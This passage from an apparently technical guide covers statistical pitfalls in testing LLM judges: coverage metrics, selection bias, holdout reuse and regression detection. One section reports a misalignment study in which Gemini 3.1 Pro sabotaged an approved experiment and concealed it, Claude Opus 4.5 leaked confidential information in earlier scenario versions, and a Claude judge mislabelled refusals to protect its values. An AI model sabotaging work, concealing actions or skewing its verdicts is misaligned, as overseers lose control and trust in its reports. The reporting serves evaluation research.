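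*RACC* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counts only a model's safety-related internal activity. It runs 100 harmful prompts through the model and extracts 64 main directions in which this activity varies, treating each as a safety concept. Six criteria then measure how well a test set covers these concepts. One counts the concepts that at least one prompt activates strongly, and another counts the pairs of concepts that a single prompt activates together.

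Higher RACC coverage helped find more failures. The researchers ranked batches of adversarial prompts by how much coverage each batch added. Of these prompts, 70% had failed to make the model misbehave. Ranking by RACC's combined scores put an average of 110 to 115 successful prompts in the top half, compared with 89 for neuron coverage. When the researchers replaced some harmful prompts with harmless ones, RACC coverage fell while neuron coverage rose.

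RACC still depends on a list, because it takes its concepts from the prompts chosen at the start. When the test prompts came from entirely different categories of harm from those initial prompts, the average of its three scores for combinations of concepts fell by 34%. Some of the criteria also reached their maximum too easily. On a Qwen model, an ordinary test set covered at least 99% of the concepts and practically all pairs, so a better one could score almost no higher. RACC needs access to a model's internal activity, and Wei and colleagues tested it on chat models, not judges.

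*Prompt Coverage Adequacy* (Tambon, Chenouard and colleagues, 2026) measures which requirements in a prompt have a test. In one example, a booking system's tests run every line of code but never check refunds or email notifications, although both are in the prompt. The method splits the prompt into requirements and asks a language model whether a test is consistent with the prompt. It then increases the model's attention to one requirement at a time. If this raises the model's confidence that the test is consistent by enough, the requirement counts as covered. The coverage score is the share of requirements that at least one test covers.

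The researchers then collected faulty programs for 156 programming tasks whose faults the existing tests had missed. A language model wrote additional tests, guided either by uncovered requirements or by lines of code that no test had run. The tests guided by requirements found 49% of the faults on one benchmark and 57% on the other, compared with 18% and 24% for those guided by unrun lines.

Better coverage may not explain the whole difference. The model guided by code coverage was given the faulty program and may have copied the program's mistakes into the expected answers. Its tests triggered 61% and 51% of the faults but usually did not flag the result as wrong. In a separate analysis, test sets with higher prompt coverage found more faults than other sets of the same size, but the advantage shrank as the sets grew.

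Tambon and colleagues tested generated code, so it is unknown whether their method would find more of a judge's errors. The method could help a team match an old, unlabelled test set to the clauses of a policy. For new cases, having the person who writes each case record which clause it tests is simpler and more reliable.

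## What goes wrong when test scenarios are chosen after the results are seen?

Many test sets for judges grow one failure at a time instead of starting from a list of scenario classes. For example, someone notices that the judge passed a transcript in which the agent skipped an identity check. The team adds the transcript to its test set, rewrites the judge's prompt and runs the set again. Arthur, a company that sells AI monitoring software, recommends a similar loop for agents, in which the team observes real behaviour, turns failures into tests, improves the agent, and keeps the tests so that the fixes stay in place. It argues that tests built from production failures reflect what users really did, not only what an engineer imagined when inventing prompts.

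After a few months, the team might have 200 cases that the judge once failed, of which it now gets 150 right. The 25% it still gets wrong depends on how hard people looked for failures and how many they have since fixed, so it is not the judge's error rate. Choosing cases based on how the judge did on them, or selection after results, also distorts comparisons between versions of a judge.

### Regression to the mean

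Suppose a judge reviews 1,000 labelled cases. On 900 easy cases its chance of an error is 0.02, and on 100 hard ones it is 0.5. The expected number of errors is:

900 × 0.02 + 100 × 0.5 = 18 + 50 = 68

The team collects these 68 cases and runs the same judge on them again. If the errors in the two runs are independent, the expected number of errors is now:

18 × 0.02 + 50 × 0.5 ≈ 25

When the team reruns the 68 cases the judge got wrong, the judge gets about 43 of them (63%) right, although nothing has changed. This is regression to the mean. Many of the original errors were partly due to chance, which doesn't affect the same cases every time. On a rerun of all 1,000 cases, the judge would also make about 43 new errors on cases it had got right before, so the total would still be about 68. The team doesn't see the new errors because it reruns only the old failures.

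Even a change that makes the judge worse can look like a fix. If a new prompt raises the error probabilities to 0.04 and 0.6, the judge makes 96 errors on the full set instead of 68. But it still gets about 37 of the 68 collected cases right, so the team would believe it had fixed more than half of the known failures.

The size of the effect depends on how random the errors are. Claude Opus 4.6's errors on the spacecraft law recurred every time Simpson and colleagues repeated the cases, so a rerun would have shown no false improvement. Other errors appear in some runs but not others, even at a temperature of zero, where a model always picks the most probable next token. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested an unchanged Qwen3-8B model twice on 200 mathematics problems at this setting. Nine answers went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. Most of this instability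 arose because the server processed many requests together. In a further test, sending the requests one at a time cut changed results from 16 to 4.

Xu and colleagues also gave the model 128 attempts at each of 60 competition problems, at a setting that allows more variation. It failed 25 of them on every attempt. In a second round of 128 attempts, the same model solved seven of those 25, each exactly once. If every newly solved problem counted as a new ability, the model would appear to have learned to solve 28% of the problems it had failed, even though it had not changed.

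*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) compared Llama 3 with Llama 3.1 by asking each model 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times. Overall accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points. Of the questions that Llama 3 had answered correctly at most twice in ten tries, 163 changed reliably, and all of them improved. Of those it had answered correctly at least eight times, 105 changed reliably, and all of them got worse. A test set built from Llama 3's failures would therefore have shown only gains. Part of this pattern is unavoidable, since a score near zero can hardly fall. Cacioli attributes another part to real differences between the versions, because physics got worse while the other three subjects improved.

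Comparing one run of each version was also misleading. It suggested a change on 329 questions, but 83 of those showed no reliable change over ten runs.

In practice, real repairs and random changes occur together. *EvoWeb* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents keep extending a web application, found that 29% of previously failed tests did better when rerun later. The agents had changed the applications between runs, and many of the improvements were real repairs. But an automated judge evaluated both runs, and the paper attributes some of the changes in results to variation in the judge.

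### Tuning to known cases

Choosing between prompts by their scores on a small test set makes the winner look better than it is. Suppose four prompts are all 80% accurate and make independent errors. On 16 cases, the highest-scoring prompt will score about 90% on average, because the team picks whichever prompt was luckiest. On 256 cases, it will score about 83%. In practice, versions of one prompt tend to fail on many of the same cases, which reduces the effect, but a team that reuses the cases for every revision chooses among many more prompts, which increases it.

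*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measured this in models that rewrote their own instructions. The tasks included sorting questions by type and bank customers' messages by purpose. In each round, a model wrote four new versions, and a program kept the best one if it beat the current version on a fixed selection set. Hu and Tang also measured accuracy on 600 cases not used for selection.

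With 16 selection cases, the final score on those cases was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than accuracy on the 600 others. With 256, the difference was 1 to 5 points. Many of the instructions had improved, especially for sorting questions, but the selection score overstated their accuracy.

Selection scores exaggerated the gain most, relative to the real gain, when the starting prompt was already good. Hu and Tang ran GEPA, an automatic prompt optimiser, from a prompt it had already improved. With 16 cases, its selection scores showed gains of 25 points on both sorting tasks, while the real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points. With 256 cases, the apparent gains were 3.0 and 3.7 points, and the real gains were 0.8 and 1.9. The original GEPA paper reported accuracy on separate test sets, so these results do not undermine its published gains.

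These were classification tasks, but a team that revises a judge's prompt until it handles 16 known failures is doing much the same thing by hand. A set of only missed failures also contains no sound cases, so a judge that flags nearly everything, like the smaller step-checking judge in *trajectory-judge*, would score almost perfectly on it.

### Coverage based on known failures

Choosing scenario classes from known failures makes coverage look complete. Suppose a team sorts its 200 known failures into eight classes and writes 59 cases for each. Its supported coverage is 100%, but only because it chose the classes to fit those failures.

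The gaps in such a list depend on how people noticed the failures. The judge in the first worked example never flagged a skipped identity check, so a list based on its flags would have no class for identity checks, and the test set would omit them too. A list based on complaints would have different gaps, because customers may complain when an agent wrongly refuses a refund but are less likely to when it wrongly grants one.

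### Two sets of difficult cases

Li and colleagues' study of pairwise judges shows how much selection can matter. It used two sets of difficult items. The first has 245 items, each of which at least one of the seven judges had got wrong, while the second has 139 items that the researchers built without regard to the judges' errors.

| | All 2,092 items | 245 items chosen by judges' errors | 139 items built independently |
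|---|---|---|---|
| Share of items with an invented fact | 25% | 62% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, accuracy on invented facts | 97% | 92.4% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini, accuracy on invented facts | 67% | 12.5% | 26.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, accuracy on omissions | 86% | 59.2% | 36.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, accuracy on omissions | 93% | 70.5% | 33.3% |

Selecting items by the judges' errors changed the mix of error types. The full benchmark has equal numbers of four kinds of error, but invented facts make up 62% of the selected items and reversed logic only 6.5%. These shares reflect what was difficult for those seven judges, and a different group would have produced a different mix.

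Selection also exaggerated the differences between judges. On invented facts, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads GPT-4o-mini by 30 points on the full benchmark, 54 points on the independent items and 80 points on the selected items. Many of the selected items entered the set because GPT-4o-mini got them wrong, which lowers its score there.

On omissions, Claude Haiku 4.5 leads Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 11 points on the selected items and trails by 3 on the independent ones. Li and colleagues conclude that the exact gap does not replicate. But Haiku also leads by 7 points on all 523 omissions in the full benchmark, so selection probably enlarged a real difference. The independent set has only 30 omissions, too few to settle the question, and its items differ from the others in ways besides how the researchers chose them.

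The set of errors also left out most of Sonnet's mistakes on omissions, so anyone who used its 245 items as a list of known failures would have missed them. An item was selected only if a judge got it wrong in the original order, in which the correct answer always came first. The judges also saw every pair in reverse order, but errors there did not count. The published accuracies imply that Sonnet gave about 146 wrong verdicts on omissions across both orders, and that roughly 115 of them were on items outside the set.

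### Failure rates from a search for failures

A team that searches for failures can measure how often each one recurs, but that figure is easy to mistake for how often it happens in use. The two are related as follows:

failure rate in use = sum over all scenarios of (share of use × failure rate in that scenario)

Rerunning a scenario estimates only its own failure rate. The search does not provide its share of use.

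Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) state this limit explicitly in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, published on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog. They thought up situations in which an AI agent might do serious harm and simulated them with Petri, a tool in which an auditing model tests another model over many turns. They then read the transcripts and revised the scenarios against particular models. Once they had a compelling case, they ran the scenario 20 times on each of about a dozen models, and GPT-5.5 classified the outcomes.

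In one scenario, an AI research agent objects to an experiment that its team has approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered without permission in 19 of 20 runs and concealed it in 11. Kimi K2.6 concealed an intervention once, and the other ten models never did in 200 runs. Gemini's concealment rate of 11 in 20 has a 95% interval of 34% to 74%, but that interval applies only to reruns of this scenario. A thousand more runs would narrow it but wouldn't show how often research agents sabotage real experiments.

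Lynch and colleagues describe their frequencies as a "rough ballpark" and say that 20 runs can show that a behaviour recurs, but not how the models rank. They developed this scenario mainly against Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so they describe the rates across models as "biased by adverse selection". Another model's low rate may mean only that nobody found the version of the scenario that would affect it.

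A small revision to a scenario can change the rate substantially. In another scenario, Claude Opus 4.5 believes its company has published a misleading safety result and helps an employee raise the matter with outsiders. It disclosed confidential information itself in none of the 20 runs of the final version, but did so more often in earlier versions, where the human intermediary was more active.

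The study also tested Claude Opus 4.8 as a judge on 18 selected transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an instruction on ethical grounds, such as a request to help with mass surveillance. The judge had to say whether Sonnet had followed the instruction, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said that this label would be used to train future models not to refuse, Opus gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 calls. When the prompt said instead that the opposite label would be penalised, it did so in 3.3%.

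The transcripts were the same in both conditions, so the comparison is strong evidence that the stated consequence influenced the judge. But the researchers chose transcripts about values that Claude models tend to defend, so 74.4% is not Claude's overall error rate as a judge. GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label in 11.1% of calls under the first prompt, but Lynch and colleagues warn that this does not make it a more reliable judge in general, because they did not search as hard for subjects that might sway it.

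### Finding failures and estimating their rate

Selection can distort a rate even if nobody has seen the tested system's results. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, compared ways of choosing a subset of tasks for testing AI agents. They used published results from ten benchmarks to measure how many failures each subset contained and how closely the agent's success rate on the subset matched its rate on the full benchmark.

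One method had Claude Sonnet 5 rate the difficulty of each task on five factors, such as how hard the fault would be to locate, and then chose the hardest tasks. Another, category partition, took tasks in turn from groups that differed in features such as the source project and the length of the description. These are the median results for 13 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems, when each method chose 100 tasks:

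| Method | Failures found | Error in the success rate, in points | Cost of running the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 27.4 | 3.3 | $45 |
| Category partition | 29.0 | 1.8 | $47 |
| Judged difficulty | 53.0 | 25.8 | $80 |

Choosing tasks by difficulty found nearly twice as many failures as choosing at random. This also made its estimate of the overall failure rate poor, because each extra failure among the 100 selected tasks raises the estimate by one percentage point. The median agent fails 27.2% of all 500 tasks. If it fails 53 of the selected 100, the estimated failure rate is 53%, which is 25.8 points too high.

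The same conflict appeared across the ten benchmarks. All six difficulty-based methods found significantly more failures than random choice but were significantly worse at estimating success rates.

Choosing tasks using past results can still give a good estimate. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (Ayyad, Wang and colleagues, 2026) groups tasks by whether an agent passed or failed them in recent full runs, then picks typical tasks from each group, keeping the overall proportions of passes and failures. With 10% of the tasks, the median error in the success rate stayed below 5%. The method needs proportions from a full run, and a collection of failures found here and there can't supply them.

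### What past failures are good for

Looking where failures are likely is still the efficient way to find them. In the worked example, the judge misses a skipped identity check in 1% of transcripts, so people would have to label about 3,000 random transcripts to find 30 misses. A search that starts from one known miss and looks for similar cases can find that many with far less work. One confirmed miss also shows that the judge can fail in this way, and a team can start to repair a serious fault before knowing how common it is.

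Rerunning past failures can also show that a known fault has returned. Suppose a repaired judge flags a skipped identity check in all ten runs, but after a model change it passes the same transcript all ten times. That reversal is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it matters whatever share of traffic such cases make up. However, a single new miss on a case the judge gets right only half the time is almost no evidence that a fault has returned.

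Some teams use separate sets of tests to measure quality and to detect regressions. Anthropic describes how Descript, whose agent helps people edit videos, regularly runs both. Old failures are well suited to the regression set, which is used to check whether a particular fault has come back, not to measure the judge's accuracy.

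## How can scenarios found after the fact still give valid evidence?

A team can use a past failure to decide what to measure, as long as it measures on other cases. The simplest design divides transcripts into a discovery set and an estimation set. People read the discovery set freely to find new kinds of failure and revise the judge's prompt. They use the estimation set only to calculate error rates. A program can assign each transcript to one of the sets at random when it arrives, before anyone has read it.

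### From one failure to an error rate

Suppose someone reading the discovery set notices that the judge passed a transcript in which an agent changed an account without an identity check. The team can get from there to an error rate in five steps:

1. Write a definition of the class, including borderline cases, that does not mention the judge's verdict.
2. Fix the version of the judge and the number of cases to collect.
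3. Collect new members of the class without looking at verdicts.
4. Run the judge on them once.
5. Report the result for all of them, leaving out the transcripts that led to the discovery.

Software can narrow the search for new members, provided it does not use the judge's flags. If 5% of all transcripts contain an account change and 1% contain an account change with a skipped check, then one in five transcripts with an account change belongs to the class. Finding 30 members among those transcripts takes about 150 labels, instead of about 3,000 among all transcripts.

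Suppose the judge misses 12 of the 30, or 40%, with a 95% interval of 25% to 58%. If the team added four missed transcripts that led to the discovery, the rate would be 16 in 34, or 47%. Those four were certain to count as misses, because the team would not have noticed them otherwise. The 40% applies only within the class, which makes up 1% of traffic, so about 0.4% of all transcripts contain a miss of this kind.

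The estimated rate is still valid if the team wrote the definition after seeing failures, even if it fitted the definition closely to them, although the rate may then apply only to a very small class. Changing the definition after seeing verdicts on the new cases makes the estimate unreliable, for example if the team decides that some of the misses were never violations. If the team uses any of the 30 cases to revise the prompt, it needs new cases for the next estimate.

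### Recording how each case was chosen

A short record for each case allows someone to work out later which cases can support an estimate.

| Case | Entered | Source | Verdict known at entry? | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 412 | 3 March | Customer complaint | Yes, the judge had passed it | Discovery |
| 507 | 9 March | Random draw from account changes | No | Estimation |
| 533 | 9 March | Fault planted by a program | No | Estimation, reported separately |

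Simpson and colleagues' test of their rule engine on LegalBench is a small example of choosing cases by a recorded random draw. To check how much hand-picking their first three tasks had inflated the engine's results, they drew six more at random from 153 candidates. Such a draw depends on a starting number called a seed. They committed the seeds, 42 and 43, to their version history before reading the task descriptions, so they could not keep redrawing until they got favourable tasks. They tuned the system on half of each task's cases and ran it once on the other half.

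The engine's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.6 shrank from 21 percentage points on the picked tasks to 0.9 on the random ones, and its lead over Claude Opus 4.7 shrank from 8 points to 1.5. The random tasks mostly had simpler rules, so the engine may still have an advantage when the rules are complicated. But the researchers had worked with all the cases from the picked tasks before setting half of them aside, which may have inflated the larger leads.

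Earlier versions of the paper wrongly counted one of the random tasks as hand-picked. The researchers could correct the totals because they had kept the results and selection method for every task. They have not yet run the two tasks selected by a third seed, 44, but because they published the seed, readers know those results are missing.

### Asking the same holdout several questions

Labels are expensive, so teams want to use one holdout for many decisions. The more a team learns from each result, the more this reuse weakens the evidence.

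Start with a judge prompt that the team fixed before using the holdout. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages, limits the chance that the accuracy measured on n random cases differs from the true accuracy by more than ε:

P(difference > ε) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to δ and solving for ε gives a margin of error:

ε = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

With 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.043, or 4.3 percentage points.

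Now suppose the holdout answers k yes-or-no questions, such as "Is this prompt at least 90% accurate?", and the team uses each answer to write the next prompt. The final prompt now depends on the holdout, so the inequality no longer applies to it directly. However, k answers can form at most 2^k sequences, and each sequence leads to one final prompt. The inequality applies to each of these possible prompts, because the team could have listed them all without seeing the holdout. The chance that it fails for at least one is no more than the sum of the separate chances:

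P(difference > ε for any possible prompt) ≤ 2^k × 2 × exp(−2nε²)

Setting this to δ gives:

ε = √((k ln 2 + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

With ten answers, the margin for 1,000 cases grows from 0.043 to 0.073. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, apply this counting argument to any analysis whose earlier results fit into k bits. The argument also works for other kinds of feedback, as long as you can count the possible sequences of answers.

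| What the team learns from 1,000 cases before the final score | Possible sequences | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 4.3 |
| 10 yes-or-no answers | 1,024 | 7.3 |
| Up to 50 yes-or-no answers, stopping at the third "yes" | 20,876 | 8.3 |
| 50 yes-or-no answers | About 10^15 | 13.8 |
| 10 exact accuracy scores | About 10^30 | 19.1 |
| Whether the judge was right on each case, for one prompt | 2^1000 | 59.0 |

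One exact score reveals about as much as ten yes-or-no answers. A list of which verdicts were right and wrong reveals so much that the guarantee becomes useless, even if the team never reads the cases. Stopping at the third "yes" keeps the margin small because it rules out most sequences of answers. Dwork and colleagues call this approach SparseValidate.

### The reusable holdout

In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, the researchers also describe Thresholdout, a program that stands between the team and the holdout. The team can see all of the discovery set. Each time it submits a prompt, the program does the following:

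1. It calculates the prompt's accuracy on the discovery set and on the holdout.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, to which it adds a little random noise, it returns the accuracy on the discovery set.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the accuracy on the holdout, with random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is 2 points. If a prompt scores 92% on the discovery set and 91% on the holdout, the team receives the figure 92% and learns only that the two scores are close. A prompt tuned too closely to the discovery set might score 97% there and 91% on the holdout. The team would then receive a figure near 91%, and the budget would shrink.

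The noise limits how much any one holdout case can affect the answers, a property called differential privacy. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014), an earlier paper by the same group, also relied on it. Differential privacy allows the number of questions to grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that relatively few of them use any of the budget.

For a judge, the discovery set has to be a random sample too, because a collection of known failures would give a very different accuracy from the holdout for almost every prompt and soon exhaust the budget. The proven guarantee also requires far more cases than people can label. The simpler of the paper's two formulas gives about 55 million for 100 questions, a budget of ten, a margin of 5 points and 95% confidence. The formula is not tight, so smaller holdouts may work in practice, but the theorem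 does not cover them.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, studied a narrower problem: how to keep the public leaderboard of a machine learning competition accurate when participants submit again and again. A leaderboard needs only each participant's best score, so their method releases less information:

1. It stores the lowest error rate so far.
2. It calculates the error rate of the new submission on the holdout.
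3. If the new rate is lower by more than a fixed step, it stores and publishes the new rate, rounded to the nearest step.
4. Otherwise it publishes the old rate again.

Suppose the best error rate so far is 12% and the step is 1 point. If a new prompt has an error rate of 11.5%, the reported rate stays at 12% because the improvement is less than a step. If it has an error rate of 10.4%, the reported rate becomes 10%. The rate can fall by a full step only a limited number of times, so most answers repeat the previous one and few sequences of answers are possible. After k submissions, the worst-case error is of the order of (log k / n)^(1/3). With exact scores, it can grow in proportion to √(k/n).

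Blum and Hardt tested this with an attack that requires no knowledge of the task. The attacker submits random labels, keeps the submissions that score above one half, and combines them by majority vote. With exact scores, the combined submission looked much better than random guessing on the 4,000 holdout labels, but it was no better on other data. The Ladder's estimate stayed within the range expected by chance. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo competition, the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. Little overfitting had occurred in that competition, so the second test shows only that the Ladder did no harm.

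The step can be hard to choose in advance, so a second version instead requires an improvement larger than one standard error of the difference between the two submissions, calculated case by case. Blum and Hardt describe this rule as mainly heuristic.

The Ladder also assumes that participants do not pool their answers. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. If five engineers each have their own Ladder on one holdout and compare results, they need about five times as many cases.

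### Why short descriptions limit overfitting

These bounds describe the worst case, and researchers have often found less overfitting on heavily reused benchmarks than the bounds allow. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tested one explanation, that successful methods usually have short descriptions. If a fixed procedure can rebuild a method from a description of b bits, only 2^b methods are possible. The counting argument then applies with b in place of k, no matter how often the developer has consulted the holdout.

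In their experiments, an agent based on Claude Opus improved a machine learning model by trial and error, seeing its score on validation data after each attempt. Another agent summarised the resulting method in at most 32 tokens. A third then rebuilt the model from the summary and the training data alone. The researchers repeated the summary and rebuild at 41 points across eight tasks, each a point where the first agent had reached a new best score. The rebuilt model matched the original to within 5% at 38 of them.

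The researchers then gave agents the validation data itself and told them to maximise the score by any means. At 38 of 102 points, the validation score was more than 10% better than the score on fresh data. Rebuilding failed to reproduce any of these 38 gains, even with summaries of 128 tokens. Rebuilding also failed at 6 of the other 64 points, so as a test for overfitting it had a recall of 100% and a specificity of 91%.

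Agents did just as well with a one-bit version of the Ladder, in which they learned only whether each new model beat the previous best. With at most 50 questions, seven improvements and 5,000 cases, its margin ranges from 2.4 points at the first improvement to 4.7 at the seventh. A developer who can work with such limited feedback gives up little to get a valid estimate.

A team could use the rebuilding test on a judge's prompt. An instruction to check identity before any account change is much easier to summarise than forty exceptions copied from holdout cases. The mathematical guarantee is weak here, because even 32 tokens allow a huge number of descriptions. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 1,000 cases, the margin is about 44 points. The guarantee also covers only the rebuilt model. None of the eight tasks involved a prompted judge, although one involved training a model to predict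 which answers people prefer.

### Agents that reuse their benchmarks

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, applied the counting argument to agents that repeatedly rewrite a system and test it on the same benchmark. They list three reasons such an agent may adopt a change that does not help. It picks the luckiest of several candidates, it runs many tests, and it uses earlier results to design later candidates. Standard corrections for multiple testing cover the first two reasons but not the third, because they assume that nobody used the test data to design the candidates.

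Their method, REUSE, tells the agent only which candidate it has promoted, if any. It compares each candidate with the current system on the cases where exactly one of them succeeds, and calculates how likely the candidate's share of wins would be if the two were equally good. The candidate must beat an error allowance that depends on the round t, the number of earlier promotions p and the number of candidates per round K:

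allowance = α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × K^(p + 1)]

C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose which earlier rounds had promotions. Multiplying it by K^p gives the number of possible histories, and one more factor of K covers the candidates in the current round. The allowances for all possible comparisons add up to no more than α, the accepted chance of any false promotion in the whole run.

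In the experiment, a language model proposed up to eight changes per round to a program that classifies forest types. Each run lasted 200 rounds, and the researchers made 30 runs with each rule. These are the results with 2,000 benchmark cases:

| Rule for promotion | Promotions per run | False promotions in all runs | True gain in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 13.0 | 75 | 7.04 |
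| 5% error allowance for each test | 6.4 | 4 | 6.45 |
| Equal share of 5% for each test | 1.3 | 0 | 2.35 |
| REUSE | 3.2 | 0 | 7.02 |

A promotion counted as false if it brought no gain on 50,000 other cases. By this measure, picking the highest score was wrong about one time in five. It still produced a final system as good as the one from REUSE, so the benefit of REUSE is confidence in each individual change.

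REUSE probably did better than equal shares because its allowance is larger in the first round, at 0.0016 per candidate compared with 0.00003. By round 10, after one promotion, REUSE's allowance has fallen to about 0.00000013, so a new candidate would have to win at least 23 disagreements without losing any. With 10,000 cases, equal shares gained 6.90 points, nearly as much as REUSE's 7.19.

### SIREN

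Teams often finish a prompt search with several good candidates and want to know how well the one they deploy will work. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a procedure for this called SIREN. It starts after the search has ended and the team has frozen a shortlist, and it requires evaluation cases that the search never used.

1. SIREN divides the evaluation cases at random into a scoring part and a held-out part.
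2. It scores every prompt on the scoring part and gives better prompts more weight.
3. It applies these weights to the prompts' scores on the held-out part.
4. It repeats this with other random divisions, ten in the experiments, and averages the results.

Within each division, no case affects both the choice of weights and the score, but over several divisions the same case does both. A simple standard error would ignore this, so SIREN uses a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by randomly reweighting the evaluation cases thousands of times. The bootstrap accounts for each case's effect on both the held-out score and the weights, but not for the search itself, so the interval can't be used to predict how a new search would turn out.

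The researchers tested 11 models on mathematics and law questions, using two search methods and four search budgets. In each of the 176 combinations, they asked whether the tuned prompts were better than the default. Reporting the best prompt's score on the evaluation cases gave the right answer in 109 combinations, while SIREN gave it in 167. That score was 1.0 to 3.1 points too high on average, depending on the subject and search method, while SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points.

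That comparison favours SIREN, because "right" and "too high" are judged against the weighted average that SIREN is designed to estimate. With the settings used, the weights are nearly equal. If one prompt scores 90% and another 80%, their weights are 52.5% and 47.5%, and SIREN reports about 85%. A team that deploys the first prompt may get close to 90%. The simplest way to estimate the best prompt's accuracy is to choose it on half of the cases and score it once on the other half.

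### Selective inference

If a team has no fresh cases but knows exactly how it selected a result, it can use selective inference, which corrects for the selection by comparing the result only with other results the team would also have selected.

Suppose a judge misses 10% of violations overall, and a team has 100 violations in each of 50 classes. It investigates any class with at least 15 misses, and one class has 17. If the true miss rate in that class were also 10%, the chance of 17 or more misses would be 2.1%, which looks like good evidence of a weakness. But the chance of reaching 15 is 7.3%, so three or four of the 50 classes would probably do so by luck alone. Among selected classes, the chance of 17 or more misses is:

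0.021 / 0.073 ≈ 0.28

The 17 misses are therefore weak evidence. A class with 22 misses would still stand out, because the corrected chance is only 0.4%.

Confidence intervals have the same problem. Banerjee (2026), in *A Leakage Bound for Confidence Sets after Black-Box Selection*, simulated 50 quantities whose true value was zero and calculated a 95% interval for whichever had the highest average. The interval contained zero only 28% of the time, because all 50 averages had to fall below their 97.5th percentile (0.975^50 ≈ 0.28). Selecting the quantity with half the data and calculating the interval from the other half raised this to 95%.

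The correction becomes harder when earlier results also influenced which data the team collected, as when it searches for more cases like the ones a judge has just missed. *Post-ADC Inference* (Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2026) treats the data collection and the choice of question as one selection process. Its method gives exact results if random measurement errors follow a normal distribution with known variance and every choice follows a recorded mathematical rule. Choices an engineer makes on a hunch after reading transcripts do not meet the second condition.

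An AI agent's choices can be just as hard to write down, but people can run the agent again. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported statistically significant results in 54% to 98% of runs. To correct such a result, the researchers rerun the agent on subsamples of the data and calculate a multiplier:

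multiplier = how often the agent picks this analysis when its result looks favourable / how often it picks it overall

The corrected p-value is the reported one multiplied by this number. In the example with 50 classes, the team investigates every class with 17 misses but only 7.3% of classes overall, so the multiplier is about 14. In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings down to nearly 5%. The correction requires many runs and an agent whose choices are stable.

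### Missing records, small classes and no random source

All of these corrections depend on knowing what the selection process could have learned or chosen. If someone opens the holdout transcripts to understand a disappointing score, nobody can count the possible answers any more. A team may define 20 new classes, test them all and report only the three with interesting results. Fresh cases do not solve that problem unless the other 17 are also on record. When the history of a set is unknown, the team should use it for discovery and collect new cases for estimation.

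Small classes leave wide margins of error even with perfect records. In a class with 59 cases, Hoeffding's margin is 18 points for a judge fixed in advance and 30 points after ten yes-or-no answers. Splitting the cases also weakens the evidence. Catching all 30 of 30 violations puts the lower bound for recall at 88%, but if the team uses half of them to choose a prompt, catching the other 15 gives a lower bound of only 78%. Collecting or planting another 30 cases usually helps more than a better correction.

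Finally, an estimate for real use needs a random sample of real use, but a new product may have no traffic to sample. The team can instead list the combinations of policy clause, fault type and conversation length that it wants to cover, commit a random seed, and write cases for the combinations that a program draws with that seed. This gives a valid estimate for that list, but once customers start using the product, the team still has to find out how often each combination occurs.

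## How can one tell that a changed judge has become worse?

MagicSchool makes AI tools for schools and checks their output with LLM judges. When a vendor upgraded the model behind one judge, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in one day. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse et al., 2026) reports that the team had to spend time establishing that only the judge had changed.

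A drop of that size is hard to overlook. But if an upgrade makes a judge miss one kind of violation, the pass rate rises slightly, which looks like an improvement.

### What can change

A judge's error rates can change for five reasons:

- **The model.** A vendor may replace the model behind an interface, sometimes without announcing it.
- **The prompt.** A team may edit the instructions or the rubric.
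- **The policy.** A new rule changes which verdicts are right, so people have to relabel the affected cases before comparing versions.
- **The serving software.** An operator may store the model's numbers with fewer bits to save money (quantisation), or process requests in different groups.
- **The systems being judged.** A new agent may make mistakes that the same judge finds harder to spot.

In the first four cases, a team can compare the old and new judges on the same labelled outputs if the old judge is still available or the team has kept its verdicts. In the last case, the team needs labels for new outputs.

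### Counting only the changed verdicts

Suppose both versions of a judge review the same 500 labelled cases.

| | New judge right | New judge wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old judge right | 441 | 12 |
| Old judge wrong | 5 | 42 |

Accuracy has fallen from 90.6% to 89.2%. In 1947 the statistician Quinn McNemar pointed out that only the cases where the two results differ matter for such a comparison, in this example 17. If the versions are equally accurate, each of these 17 is as likely to be newly right as newly wrong, like the toss of a coin. The exact form of McNemar's test asks how often 17 tosses would come out at least this unevenly:

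p = 2 × P(12 or more heads in 17 tosses) = 2 × 9,402 / 131,072 ≈ 0.14

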